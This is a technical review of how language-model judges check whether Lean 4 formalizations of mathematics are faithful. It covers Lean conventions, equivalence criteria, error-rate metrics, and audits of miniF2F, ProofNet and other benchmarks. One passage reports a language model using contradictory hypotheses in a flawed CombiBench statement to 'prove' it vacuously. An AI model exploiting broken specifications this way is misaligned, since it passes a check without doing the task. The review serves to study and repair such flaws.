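# Agreement between language-model judges and expert annotators on the faithfulness of formalized mathematical statements

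## What a faithfulness judge decides and how its verdicts are scored

Autoformalization is the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Language models now do this at scale, and the output for a single statement is called a *formalization*. Most research on autoformalization uses the proof assistant Lean 4 and its library Mathlib, which contains hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems, according to *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Lean turns a finished proof into an explicit proof object and passes it to the *kernel*, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as a basic difference from some other proof assistants.

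The kernel guarantees only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) draw a trust boundary around the kernel that excludes both the match between the formal statement and the informal problem and the correctness of the informal problem itself. In studies of translation, the formalization often ends in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so Lean checks only syntax and types. A formalization that passes this check is said to *compile*.

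A formalization is *faithful* if it states what the informal text states. One that compiles but is not faithful is a *misformalization*. Misformalizations are common. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight translation systems and found a gap of 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points between the outputs that compiled and those that also passed its test of faithfulness. Mathematicians can check faithfulness, but not as fast as models produce statements. Researchers therefore use a *judge*, a language model that receives the informal statement with its formalization and returns a verdict or a grade. They test the judge against *expert labels*, the verdicts of human annotators on the same pairs.

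### How a statement can compile and mean something else

A first course in analysis includes the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Here is a Lean version for sets of real numbers.

```
theorem max_on_compact (K : Set ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K)
    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The formal statement compiles, but it is false when K is empty. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but the conclusion requires a point of K, and the empty set has none. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses this theorem as its motivating example and labels as faithful the version that also assumes K is nonempty. The English sentence doesn't state that assumption either, but mathematicians make it without noticing, so the more literal translation is the wrong one.

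Other misformalizations come from conventions familiar to Lean users but not to textbook readers, most often the one for subtracting natural numbers. In Lean, the result must also be a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the true answer would be negative. The documentation in mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* calls this 0 a "garbage value". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard showed a beginner on the Lean community's forum that 5 − 6 evaluates to 0 in the naturals and to −1 in the integers (Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2018)). Another user, in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), had proved in one line that a − N·((a + b)/N) ≥ 0 for all naturals and thought this was a contradiction, since N = b = 1 seems to give −1 ≥ 0. Lean computes the left side as 0 in that case, and the theorem is trivially true because every natural number is at least 0.

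Division works the same way. Dividing by zero returns 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. Because division by zero has a default value, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, and nobody has to supply a proof that c is nonzero. Buzzard calls this the canonical example in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023). If someone writes a quotient and forgets to exclude zero, the statement still compiles, but its case at zero is a claim that the author of the text never made.

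Mathlib extends the convention to matrices by defining the inverse of a singular matrix as the zero matrix. One exercise in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is to prove that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity. Their translation agent formalized closure under inverses as the assumption that whenever A lies in G, so does A⁻¹. This follows the exercise's wording but loses its implicit assumption that the inverses exist. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies both closure conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

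The last convention concerns types, which can carry hypotheses. Writing `(n : ℕ)` for "a positive integer n" allows n = 0 unless a separate hypothesis rules it out. Conversely, a variable of type `{x : ℝ // 0 < x}` is positive without a separate hypothesis, and a bracketed `[FiniteDimensional ℂ V]` restricts the theorem to finite-dimensional spaces. A reader who checks only the named hypotheses will miss both restrictions. Types can also carry part of the conclusion. One exercise asks for a proof that the map x ↦ (x, 1) from a group G to G × H is an injective homomorphism. The Lean output that Zhang and colleagues examined asserts only that `MonoidHom.inl G H` is injective, because the type of that map already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two of their three human reviewers rejected the output and one accepted it. All three could read the Lean, but they had no rule for whether a property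 supplied by a type counts as stated.

A statement with contradictory hypotheses, such as n < 3 and n > 5, is a kind of misformalization that needs no special convention. It is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true whatever its conclusion.

### Three criteria of faithfulness

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines autoformalization relative to a chosen criterion of semantic equivalence, and allows a text to have several correct formalizations under that criterion. Of the three criteria in use, the strictest requires the formalization to restate the text. A looser one requires it to be provably equivalent to the text. The loosest requires only that it imply the text, so that a proof of the Lean statement yields a proof of the informal one.

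They differ on the text "if an integer n is even, then n² is even". In the table, "equivalent" and "implies" apply only when the argument uses the statement it starts from.

| Formalization | Restates the text | Equivalent to it | Implies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `∀ n : ℤ, Even n → Even (n^2)` | yes | yes | yes |
| `∀ n : ℤ, ¬ Even (n^2) → ¬ Even n` | no | yes | yes |
| `∀ n m : ℤ, Even n → Even (n * m)` | no | no | yes |
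| `∀ n : ℤ, 4 ∣ n → Even (n^2)` | no | no | no |

The second row is the contrapositive, which is logically equivalent to the original statement. The third row is a more general theorem, which reduces to the original statement when m = n. The fourth row covers only multiples of 4.

**Restating the text.** Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, pass a formalization only if it differs from the text by nothing more than conversions a reader can see at a glance. Of 150 formalizations that experts had labelled consistent with their texts, only 94 met this standard. Another 36 were equivalent to the text, but showing this took an argument. A formalization also can't rely on context from outside the problem. For example, one problem asks for a proof that normal operators on complex inner-product spaces always have square roots. Its formalization adds that the space is finite-dimensional, which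 the source textbook assumes throughout. The experts accepted it, but Zhao and colleagues agree with rejecting it because the condition isn't in the text of the problem. Applied literally, the same rule would also reject the extreme value theorem with nonemptiness added, which is the version most mathematicians would call correct.

They are this strict because, once an argued equivalence counts as faithful, someone has to decide how long the argument may be, and they see no unambiguous place to draw that line. A judge prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) takes a similar approach. It has the judge compare relations, objects, order, quantifiers and numeric bounds, and consult only the informal text it has been given.

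**Provable equivalence.** People often apply this criterion informally. In *M2F* (2026), for example, auditors accept a Lean statement if and only if they judge it equivalent in mathematical content to the source excerpt. Lean can check equivalence only between two formal statements, so an automated check needs a trusted reference formalization in place of the source text. Any error in that reference then carries over into the verdict.

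Taken literally, provable equivalence is far too loose a test of faithfulness. Any two theorems are equivalent, since one can prove each separately and ignore the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, pair 1 + 1 = 2 with Fermat's Last Theorem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a case from a real benchmark, the competition problem amc12b_2003_p6, whose informal and formal versions are both correct and provable but don't translate each other. A better prover makes this looseness worse because it finds more of these empty equivalences. When Li and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, it proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs under two of their four prompts.

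The remedy is to restrict which proofs count. BEq and BEq+, two programs that search for a proof in each direction, limit the available proof commands and check that the other statement's name appears in the proof. BEq+ still accepted 94 to 96% of pairs that Yu and colleagues chose to be unrelated but logically equivalent. Li and colleagues instead require a chain of permitted steps from each statement to the other. The steps are logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations and "if and only if" theorems already in the library, changes of variables, and a few purely logical weakenings. Yu and colleagues compare hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusion with conclusion, which rules out the contrapositive. These restrictions bring equivalence much closer to restatement.

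In all these programs, a proof that passes shows that the two statements are equivalent, but a failed search does not show that they differ. A failed search therefore should not be scored as a rejection. The program of Yu and colleagues returns "inconclusive" in that case unless it can certify a difference.

Meek and colleagues ask their judge whether the Lean statement implies the textbook statement and whether the textbook statement implies the Lean one. If both implications hold, the formalization is "Faithful". If only the first holds, it is "Stronger", which they also count as acceptable. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook statement, the formalization is normally "Different" and fails. The rubric also requires semantic similarity, which excludes unrelated theorems. For example, one formalization replaced a textbook theorem about n × n matrices for arbitrary n with seven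 Lean theorems for n = 1 to 7. It is "Different" because those seven cases don't imply the general theorem.

Adding a hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, though it is easy to get this backwards. If the text claims that A and H together give G, a formalization claiming that A alone gives G is stronger, and the text's claim follows from it. If the text claims that A gives both G and H, a formalization that drops H from the conclusion is weaker, and the text's full claim does not follow from it. In general, a formalization is allowed to assume less than the text or conclude more.

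The criteria lead to different verdicts on the floor-equation problem from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. In the source, a = p/q, where p and q are relatively prime positive integers. The formalization, which experts had labelled consistent, lets a be any rational number, including zero and negative values. According to Zhao and colleagues, a proof of the Lean statement transfers to the source, but the two statements differ in meaning.

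The right criterion depends on what the formalization is for. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) makes this argument for specifications. A formula that guards against unsafe artifacts must be sufficient, meaning that the intended rule admits everything the formula admits, but the two need not be equivalent. For a benchmark problem, however, a statement stronger than the one in the text may be much harder to prove, and the scores then measure something other than performance on the original problem.

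In agreement studies, the judge and the expert must therefore apply the same criterion. Zhang and colleagues count a formalization as faithful if it expresses "the same mathematical claim" as the text. Their judge grades each formalization from 0 to 10 and accepts it if the grade is at least 9. A formalization that is strengthened or weakened in an important way gets 7 or 8. Their human reviewers used the same scale and threshold. The general theorem about n · m in the table above would probably fail under this rubric and pass under that of Meek and colleagues, and both verdicts would be correct by their own criteria. Changing the criterion can thus change a judge's measured error rates substantially even when the judge stays the same.

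### Counting agreements and errors

Under a fixed criterion, each formalization has a verdict from the judge and a label from the experts, so it falls into one of four cells. In a hypothetical set of 100 compiling formalizations, the experts label 70 faithful and 30 unfaithful, and the judge errs on 10% of each group.

| | Expert: faithful | Expert: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 63 | 3 | 66 |
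| **Judge rejects** | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Each column gives the judge's error rate on formalizations with one expert label. The *false acceptance rate*, m, is the share of unfaithful formalizations that the judge accepts, here 3/30. The *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of faithful ones that it rejects, here 7/70.

Reading along the rows shows how likely the experts are to confirm each of the judge's verdicts. The *precision of acceptances* is 63/66, or 95%, and the *precision of rejections* is 27/34, or 79%. So a judge that errs on 10% of faithful formalizations and 10% of unfaithful ones is wrong in one of every 22 acceptances and about one of every five rejections. The two precisions differ only because there are more faithful formalizations than unfaithful ones.

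That makes the *unfaithful share*, e, the third number to ask for. Zhang and colleagues write the precision of rejections as

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

With e = 30% and m = f = 10%, this gives the 79% above. If the same judge grades a much better translation system with e = 1%, its precision is only 8%, so more than nine in ten of its rejections are of faithful formalizations. An error rate measured on one system can carry over to another if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both, but precision carries over only if e is similar too.

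Raw agreement hides this. It is (63 + 27)/100 = 90% in the table, and it is still 90% when e falls to 1%. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts on 70% of the hypothetical set and on 99% of the set with e = 1%, without having read a line. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement of this sort. It compares the observed agreement p with the agreement c expected if judge and experts gave out their verdicts independently, each at their own overall rate:

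kappa = (p − c)/(1 − c).

In the table the judge accepts 66% and the experts accept 70%, so the expected agreement by chance is 0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.564. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.564)/(1 − 0.564), about 0.77. The judge that accepts everything gets 0. At e = 1%, the judge with 10% error rates drops to about 0.14, so kappa also depends on the unfaithful share and can't be compared between sets where that share is very different. The four counts are more informative than any single figure derived from them.

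Papers seldom report m and f under those names. They report "precision" and "recall", whose meanings depend on which class a paper treats as positive. The positive class is accepted formalizations for Zhang and colleagues, equivalent pairs for Li and colleagues, inconsistent statements for Zhao and colleagues, and flagged defects for Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

| Positive class | "Recall" | "Precision" | "False positive" |
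|---|---|---|---|
| faithful, accepted, equivalent | 1 − f | precision of acceptances | an unfaithful formalization accepted |
| unfaithful, inconsistent, defective | 1 − m | precision of rejections | a faithful formalization rejected |

Two published recall figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 0.820 for a plain language-model judge, which is the share of expert-labelled inconsistent statements that it caught. It accepted the other 27 of 150, so m is 18%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 61.8% for BEq+, which is the share of equivalent pairs that the program certified. It failed to certify the other 38.2%, which is f, while m was about 1%, or 10 pairs out of 934.

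The value of m also depends on which outputs are included in the table. In one audit by Zhang and colleagues, an output passed only if it compiled and two language models both graded it 9 or higher. Of 59 outputs, 44 passed and 10 failed in agreement with the reviewers' majority, while 2 passed and 3 failed against it. Six of the 10 that failed in agreement hadn't compiled, and the protocol automatically counts such outputs as unfaithful. With those six included, m is 2 of 12, or 17%. Among the outputs that compiled, which were the only ones the judges had to decide, m is 2 of only 6, or 33%.

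## What experts found in miniF2F and ProofNet, and the label sets built since

All of these counts depend on the expert labels, and many of those labels come from efforts to repair two benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 problems, most from competitions, and ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Both pair each informal problem with a Lean statement written by hand. Researchers use these Lean statements to test automated provers and as references for equivalence checkers such as BEq+, so a mistake in a statement distorts both kinds of result.

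### Errors in ProofNet

ProofNet was first written in Lean 3. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that two Lean 4 versions were direct translations with few changes. They checked the entries by hand and found formalization mistakes in 118 of the 371 (31.8%). They then corrected the Lean statements and released the result as ProofNet#. Because they left the informal statements unchanged, earlier results scored by humans remain comparable, but results scored by automatic comparison with the published Lean statements do not, since a system that formalized one of those 118 exercises correctly could fail the comparison.

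One ProofNet exercise concerns groups of order 312. The task is to show that, for at least one prime factor p of 312, such a group has a Sylow p-subgroup that is normal. (A Sylow p-subgroup is maximal among subgroups whose order is a power of p.) The Lean statement that Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote requires only a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some natural number p, which need not be prime or divide 312. When p = 1, the trivial subgroup is a Sylow p-subgroup, and it is normal in every group. The statement compiles and is true, but proving it requires no facts about groups of order 312.

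Other reported errors are more debatable. In an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook, T is a linear map from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W, and the task is to find a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only in 0 and has the same image under T as V does. The Lean statement omits "finite-dimensional", which makes it more general than the exercise. It is still true, because the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space of T is the required U. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless list the omission as a missing hypothesis that the theorem needs. The Lean statement fails if a formalization must restate the exercise, but it passes the criterion of Meek and colleagues, who accept stronger statements. An expert who believed the general theorem false would reject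 it for the wrong reason.

### What the 40% figure for miniF2F contains

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* audits miniF2F from the standpoint of a system entering an olympiad. The system reads the problem in English, formalizes it and proves the result, and it earns credit only if the proof answers the original question. Any change that makes the problem easier therefore counts as a defect, even if the formal statement is true and closely related to the text.

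They estimate that approximately 40% of the formal statements contain an error. They also report the sizes of three groups of defective statements, based on their later experiments with automated provers.

| Defect in the original Lean statement | Test set | Validation set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Simplified | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 | 81 |
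| Total | 98 | 87 | 185 |

If the groups don't overlap, they contain 185 of the 488 problems, or 38%, which accounts for most of the 40%. Only 16 of the 185 are unprovable. The auditors considered the other 169 easier than the source.

The unprovable statements are the clearest errors. In one, the formalizer left out a pair of parentheses in an inequality about a product. Another has the hypothesis r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and the conclusion r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. For negative r, Lean's real power r^(1/3) is half the cube root of |r|, not the negative cube root taught in school. Some negative r therefore satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion, which the auditors proved in Lean. The statement can be repaired by assuming r ≥ 0 or by defining the school version of the root, and the auditors chose the second repair for their corrected benchmark.

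The simplified statements are more varied. One competition problem is to find the maximum of an expression in three nonnegative integers whose sum is 12. The answer is 112, but the original Lean statement is only that the expression is at most 112. This is a misformalization by almost any standard, because it omits the claim that some choice of integers reaches 112 and would still be true if the maximum were smaller.

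Three other examples are harder to call:

- A problem from the 1990 AIME, an American competition, asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The Lean version assumes that the three denominators are nonzero. The auditors removed those assumptions because the text doesn't state them and the proof doesn't need them. But the equation makes no sense unless they hold, so a mathematician might have added them to be careful.
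- A problem about logarithms to various bases appears in Lean with each log_c a written as log a / log c. The auditors restored the original notation. Mathlib defines the logarithm to base c as exactly this quotient, so the two versions have the same content.
- A problem asks for the distance between the two intersections of y = x² and x + y = 1. The Lean version takes two different points by their coordinates, assumes that both lie on both curves, and computes the distance. The auditors class it as excessively simplified, and their version uses sets in a two-dimensional Euclidean space.

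Under provable equivalence, all three originals are defensible. The auditors have good evidence that their changes affect difficulty. The prover Goedel-V2 solved 31 of the 36 excessively simplified problems in the validation set before correction and only 19 after. Of the 48 problems that were merely simplified, it solved 38 before and 35 after. But a prover can fail because it has to unfold a definition, and whether a statement means the same as the text doesn't depend on that. The 40% is therefore the share of statements that depart from the olympiad standard, and the share with a wrong meaning is smaller by an unknown amount.

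*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* also gives two larger figures: discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrections to over 300 Lean statements. Some discrepancies came from the English side, where problems lacked hypotheses, gave a wrong solution, or asked for an answer that appeared only in the Lean version. The auditors released two corrected benchmarks. In miniF2F-v2s, the informal statement includes the answer wherever the formal one does. miniF2F-v2c restores the original competition wording, including the multiple-choice options.

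The corrections also contain mistakes. In the paper's printed v2c version of the logarithm problem, the Lean statement lists the choices 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the choices in the competition include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The Lean statement is still true because the right answer, 2, is on both lists.

### Expert scores for translation systems

The same experts also rescored systems whose accuracy earlier papers had measured automatically. The developers of Herald, a model that translates English mathematics into Lean, had reported about 97% on miniF2F using a language-model judge. In that design, one model translates the Lean statement back into English and a second compares the result with the original problem. The auditors reran it with a newer comparison model, DeepSeek-V3, and had Lean experts check the translations by hand. They did the same for a second translation system, the Kimina autoformalizer.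 These are the shares of problems with a translation counted as faithful on the original test set:

| Setting | System | Judge | Lean experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 outputs per problem | Herald | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Up to 128 outputs per problem | Kimina | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| One output per problem | Herald | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| One output per problem | Kimina | 58.6% | 88.1% |

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* concludes that Herald's accuracy is 66%, averaged over the test and validation sets, rather than 97%. However, in the 128-output setting the experts scored only the first output that compiled, while the judge could accept any of the 128. With m = 5% and independent errors, a judge would accept at least one of 128 unfaithful outputs 99.9% of the time. The 35-point gap in the first row is therefore a reason to be cautious about scores that count a problem as solved when any output passes,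 but it is not an estimate of m or proof that the judge is very lenient.

With one output per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts in every comparison except Herald on the validation half of v2s, where the judge accepted 50.4% and the experts 48.0%. For Kimina, the judge accepted 58.6% and the experts 88.1%. If they scored the same Kimina outputs, the judge rejected faithful translations for at least 29.5% of the problems, or at least 33% of the translations the experts accepted. With several outputs per problem, the judge was more lenient than the experts. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* suggests that the judge hallucinates more when it has more samples, but the extra chances to accept an unfaithful translation could explain the reversal without any change in the judge's behaviour.

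Lean experts also classified the translation failures on the test set, except for outputs that didn't compile, which Lean had identified. The figures below are shares of each system's failures. The third system, o4-mini, is a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Class of failure | Herald | Kimina | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 7.5% | 28.6% | 80.4% |
| Wrong, missing or incomplete statement | 17.5% | 57.1% | 6.5% |
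| Maximum or minimum wrongly formalized | 16.3% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Wrong type | 16.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Assumptions missing | 12.5% | 0 | 2.2% |
| Assumptions added | 3.8% | 7.1% | 0 |
| Other, including classes by topic | 26.3% | 0 | 4.3% |

Lean had already rejected most of o4-mini's failures, so a judge would not need to assess them. Most of Herald's failures compile and would reach the judge. The classification is rough because it mixes kinds of mistakes with topics, such as digits or common divisors. The Kimina column may also rest on very few cases, since all its percentages are multiples of one fourteenth.

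Misformalizations also affect the scores of complete systems that translate a problem and then prove it. When the Kimina autoformalizer was paired with a 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover, Lean accepted proofs for 60.2% of the problems in the original test set. The score fell to 35.2% after the auditors stopped counting proofs of oversimplified statements.

### A wider audit with static checkers

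Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath (5,560 problems), ProverBench (325) and CombiBench (100). They sorted the faults by the repair each one needs.

| Category | Subcategory | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Specification | missing hypothesis, extra constraint, incomplete problem |
| Fidelity | Formalization | mistranslated premise or goal, contradictory hypotheses |
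| Fidelity | Domain and definition | wrong type, wrong library concept |
| Fidelity | Lean encoding | truncated subtraction, unguarded division |
| Evaluation | Proof acceptance | improper axioms, unsafe proof commands |
| Maintenance | Decay | changes in Lean or Mathlib |
| Maintenance | Benchmark defects | false or ambiguous informal problem, unprovable statement |

Only the fidelity faults are misformalizations. Reading statements more closely won't help with a bug in the software that accepts proofs, and a stricter proof checker won't restore a lost hypothesis. The source problem itself can also be wrong. One ProverBench problem gives the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side should be u + x√3, and a faithful formalization of the problem as written would be false.

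An early CombiBench statement about an infinite word with minimal period N shows how contradictory hypotheses arise. The formalizer expressed minimality by saying that no natural number N′ smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 leaves it unchanged, so Lean can prove that 0 is a period. The hypothesis is therefore false for every word, and the theorem is vacuous. A language model found the contradiction and used it to "prove" the theorem. Restricting the condition to 0 < N′ < N fixes the statement.

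Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not distinguish consistently between specification and formalization errors. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and then for the cases of equality, and the miniF2F statement omits the second part. Their main text lists this as a formalization error, but their appendix classifies missing parts of a question as specification errors. They also describe specification errors as making a statement weaker and easier to prove. This is true when part of a question is omitted, but omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger.

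To search at scale, they wrote static checkers, programs that inspect a statement without trying to prove it. Most look for a risky pattern and then try to prove that it is harmless. For a/b, for example, a checker tries to derive b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses and reports a finding if it fails. Other checkers can prove that a fault exists. One tests small values, such as integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample, another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and a third finds declared axioms.

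The checkers reported 4,833 findings on 13 released versions of the benchmarks, 398 of them with a certificate. Of the certified findings, 199 appear to be axiom declarations in ProverBench. An axiom lets a prover cite a claim instead of proving it, which invalidates the test, but the claim may still match its informal text. Another 79 findings are counterexamples.

Neither total gives an error rate. The 13 versions contain 10,318 problems, but the five underlying benchmarks have only 6,844. Seven versions are of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same formalizations split differently into training and test sets, so their 74 findings are counted twice. A single statement can also trigger several checkers, which is why ProverBench has 370 findings for 325 problems. Many findings are false alarms, because the checkers can fail to detect a hypothesis inside a type or structure that makes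 a division safe. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench findings by hand and found that 42 were real and 13 were false alarms.

The checkers also miss most of what a reader would catch. In a Lean 4 version of the original ProofNet, they certified 5 errors, whereas Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 entries, so the certificates cover at most about 4% of those entries. But the checkers also certified one issue in ProofNet# and eight in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F, including three counterexamples in each version. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* says every problem in its corrected versions has a formal proof. A false statement can't have one, so this claim conflicts with the counterexamples unless the two papers used different files.

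Errors in formal statements can lower or raise prover scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the flawed statements, which were unprovable. After correction, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. Weakened statements raise scores, and the provers' pass rates fell when the repaired statements in ProofNet# replaced them.

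### Language models as auditors of known errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on mistakes of meaning that a static checker can't detect, using 92 problems: 34 from CombiBench, 23 from ProverBench, 22 from FormalMath and 13 from ProofNet. The labels came from users' error reports, differences between ProofNet and ProofNet#, and changes between versions of CombiBench. So most of the problems are ones where somebody had already noticed something wrong, and they can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

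Each prompt defined one type of error, gave three worked examples, and asked whether the error was present. There were six types, so each model answered 552 yes-or-no questions. The positive class is "this error is present".

| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 0.87 | 0.30 | 68.1% |
| Gemini Flash with extended reasoning | 0.85 | 0.30 | 65.2% |
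| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.91 | 0.24 | 54.6% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.80 | 0.28 | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 39.1% |

The models found most of the labelled errors, but at least seven in ten of their alarms were wrong. The three columns together imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about 15 to 17% of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time, more often than any of the models, but would have found no errors. By the same calculation, Sonnet with extended reasoning wrongly answered "yes" to roughly 35% of the questions whose right answer was "no", and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did so for roughly 52%.

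Those rates are for individual questions about one error type, so they can't be used as f. If a statement has a wrong type and the model reports a missing hypothesis, the scoring counts a false alarm, even though the model would have been right to reject the statement. Some of the low precision may come from the unstable categories. Sonnet with extended reasoning had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.57 for wrong definitions and 0.51 for specification errors, but only 0.18 for formalization errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the last score is low because detecting such errors requires deeper understanding. Another possible reason is that they themselves had difficulty separating formalization errors from specification errors.

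They recommend using these prompts as a first screen and having a human decide each flagged case. This is sensible when missing an error is much worse than reviewing a statement unnecessarily.

### Four label sets for scoring judges

Measuring m and f requires both faithful and unfaithful formalizations, each with one overall verdict. Four public sets have this form. They differ in who made the mistakes and how common the mistakes are, and both affect a judge's score.

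**ConsistencyCheck** contains 859 published formal statements, as many as miniF2F and ProofNet combined. Experts labelled each one faithful or unfaithful. People wrote these statements, so the set tests whether a judge detects human mistakes, whereas a judge normally assesses the output of translation models. The benchmarks and several corrected versions have also been public for some time, so a judge's training data may include the correct version of a flawed statement.

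Poiroux and colleagues built **ProofNetVerif**, a set of 3,752 labeled rows, from formalizations of the ProofNet exercises that they had sampled from language models and graded by hand. They evaluated every formalization twice to reduce mistakes, though this would be a weaker safeguard if the same person did both evaluations. Each row has the informal statement, a reference formalization, the model's formalization and a yes-or-no label for whether the model's formalization is semantically equivalent to the informal statement. The labels are 1,142 equivalent and 2,610 not equivalent, so a judge that rejected everything would be 70% accurate.

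Each row of ProofNetVerif includes a reference formalization, so the dataset is also suitable for testing equivalence checkers. BEq+ certified 48.3% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 30.9% for a simpler version that relied on a single proof command.

ProofNetVerif has about ten rows for every ProofNet exercise. If an annotator misunderstood an exercise, the error could affect all of its rows, so the set provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. The models are also old. Poiroux and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Llemma 7B, and GPT-4o formalized 31.0% of ProofNet correctly before they improved its results by sampling and filtering many outputs. A current system probably makes fewer gross mistakes, and the subtler ones that remain would be harder for a judge to catch. In that case, a value of m from ProofNetVerif would be too optimistic.

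**CriticLeanBench** accompanies CriticLean, a family of models trained specifically as judges. According to *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026), CriticLeanBench and ConsistencyCheck are both limited to olympiad or undergraduate mathematics, and to theorem statements without definitions.

Patel and colleagues built **MA-Align** to fill that gap. They extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and had gpt-oss-120b formalize some of them. For MA-Align they chose 200 formalizations that compile and labeled each "aligned" or "misaligned" according to whether it has the same mathematical meaning as its source. The published scores are consistent with a split of 100 definitions and 100 statements. The project's annotators hold at least an undergraduate degree in mathematics, a modest minimum for judging graduate material in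 Lean.

Patel and colleagues chose the 200 items to make the two labels more equal in number. This gives enough cases of both kinds to estimate m and f, but the share of unfaithful items in MA-Align doesn't reflect the share in gpt-oss-120b's ordinary output, so the precision of a judge's rejections on MA-Align won't carry over to ordinary use.

The informal statement in a pair can also be flawed. In a sample of 250 passages that the extraction program took from the textbooks, 90.4% were complete and of the right type. One complete passage asks the reader to find two fundamental matrices for "the linear homogeneous system in Example 5.1.11". Nobody can tell what a faithful formalization would be without that example. If MA-Align contains such passages, their labels depend on how the annotator supplied the missing information.

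Each half of MA-Align has only 100 items, so chance also affects a judge's measured accuracy. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72 to 88%. Two judges whose accuracies differ by 5 points on one half may be equally good.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which items are chosen. The judge in *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) was 85.7% accurate on ConsistencyCheck and 88.8% on ProofNetVerif. Three Lean annotators also reviewed 45 formalizations, chosen to include many that compile but change the meaning in ways that are easy to miss, and the judge agreed with them on only 71.1%.

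All four public sets are mathematical, so they don't test judges on specifications for computer programs. Those specifications can also misstate what was intended, and a proof can show only that a program meets its specification as written. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, whose developers had to revise the formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended. A judge's error rates on textbook theorems may not hold for program specifications.

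## How judges are built and how well they match public expert labels

Researchers have tested several kinds of judges on labelled sets like these. Some use a model to compare the informal statement with its formalization in one step. Others split the comparison into several steps, use a model trained for the task, or combine several scores.

### A single prompt

In the simplest design, the prompt contains the informal statement, the formalization, a description of the task and sometimes a few worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a fixed phrase, such as "Final Answer: TRUE", which a short program looks for. If the phrase is missing, the item has no verdict, and researchers must drop it or count it as an error.

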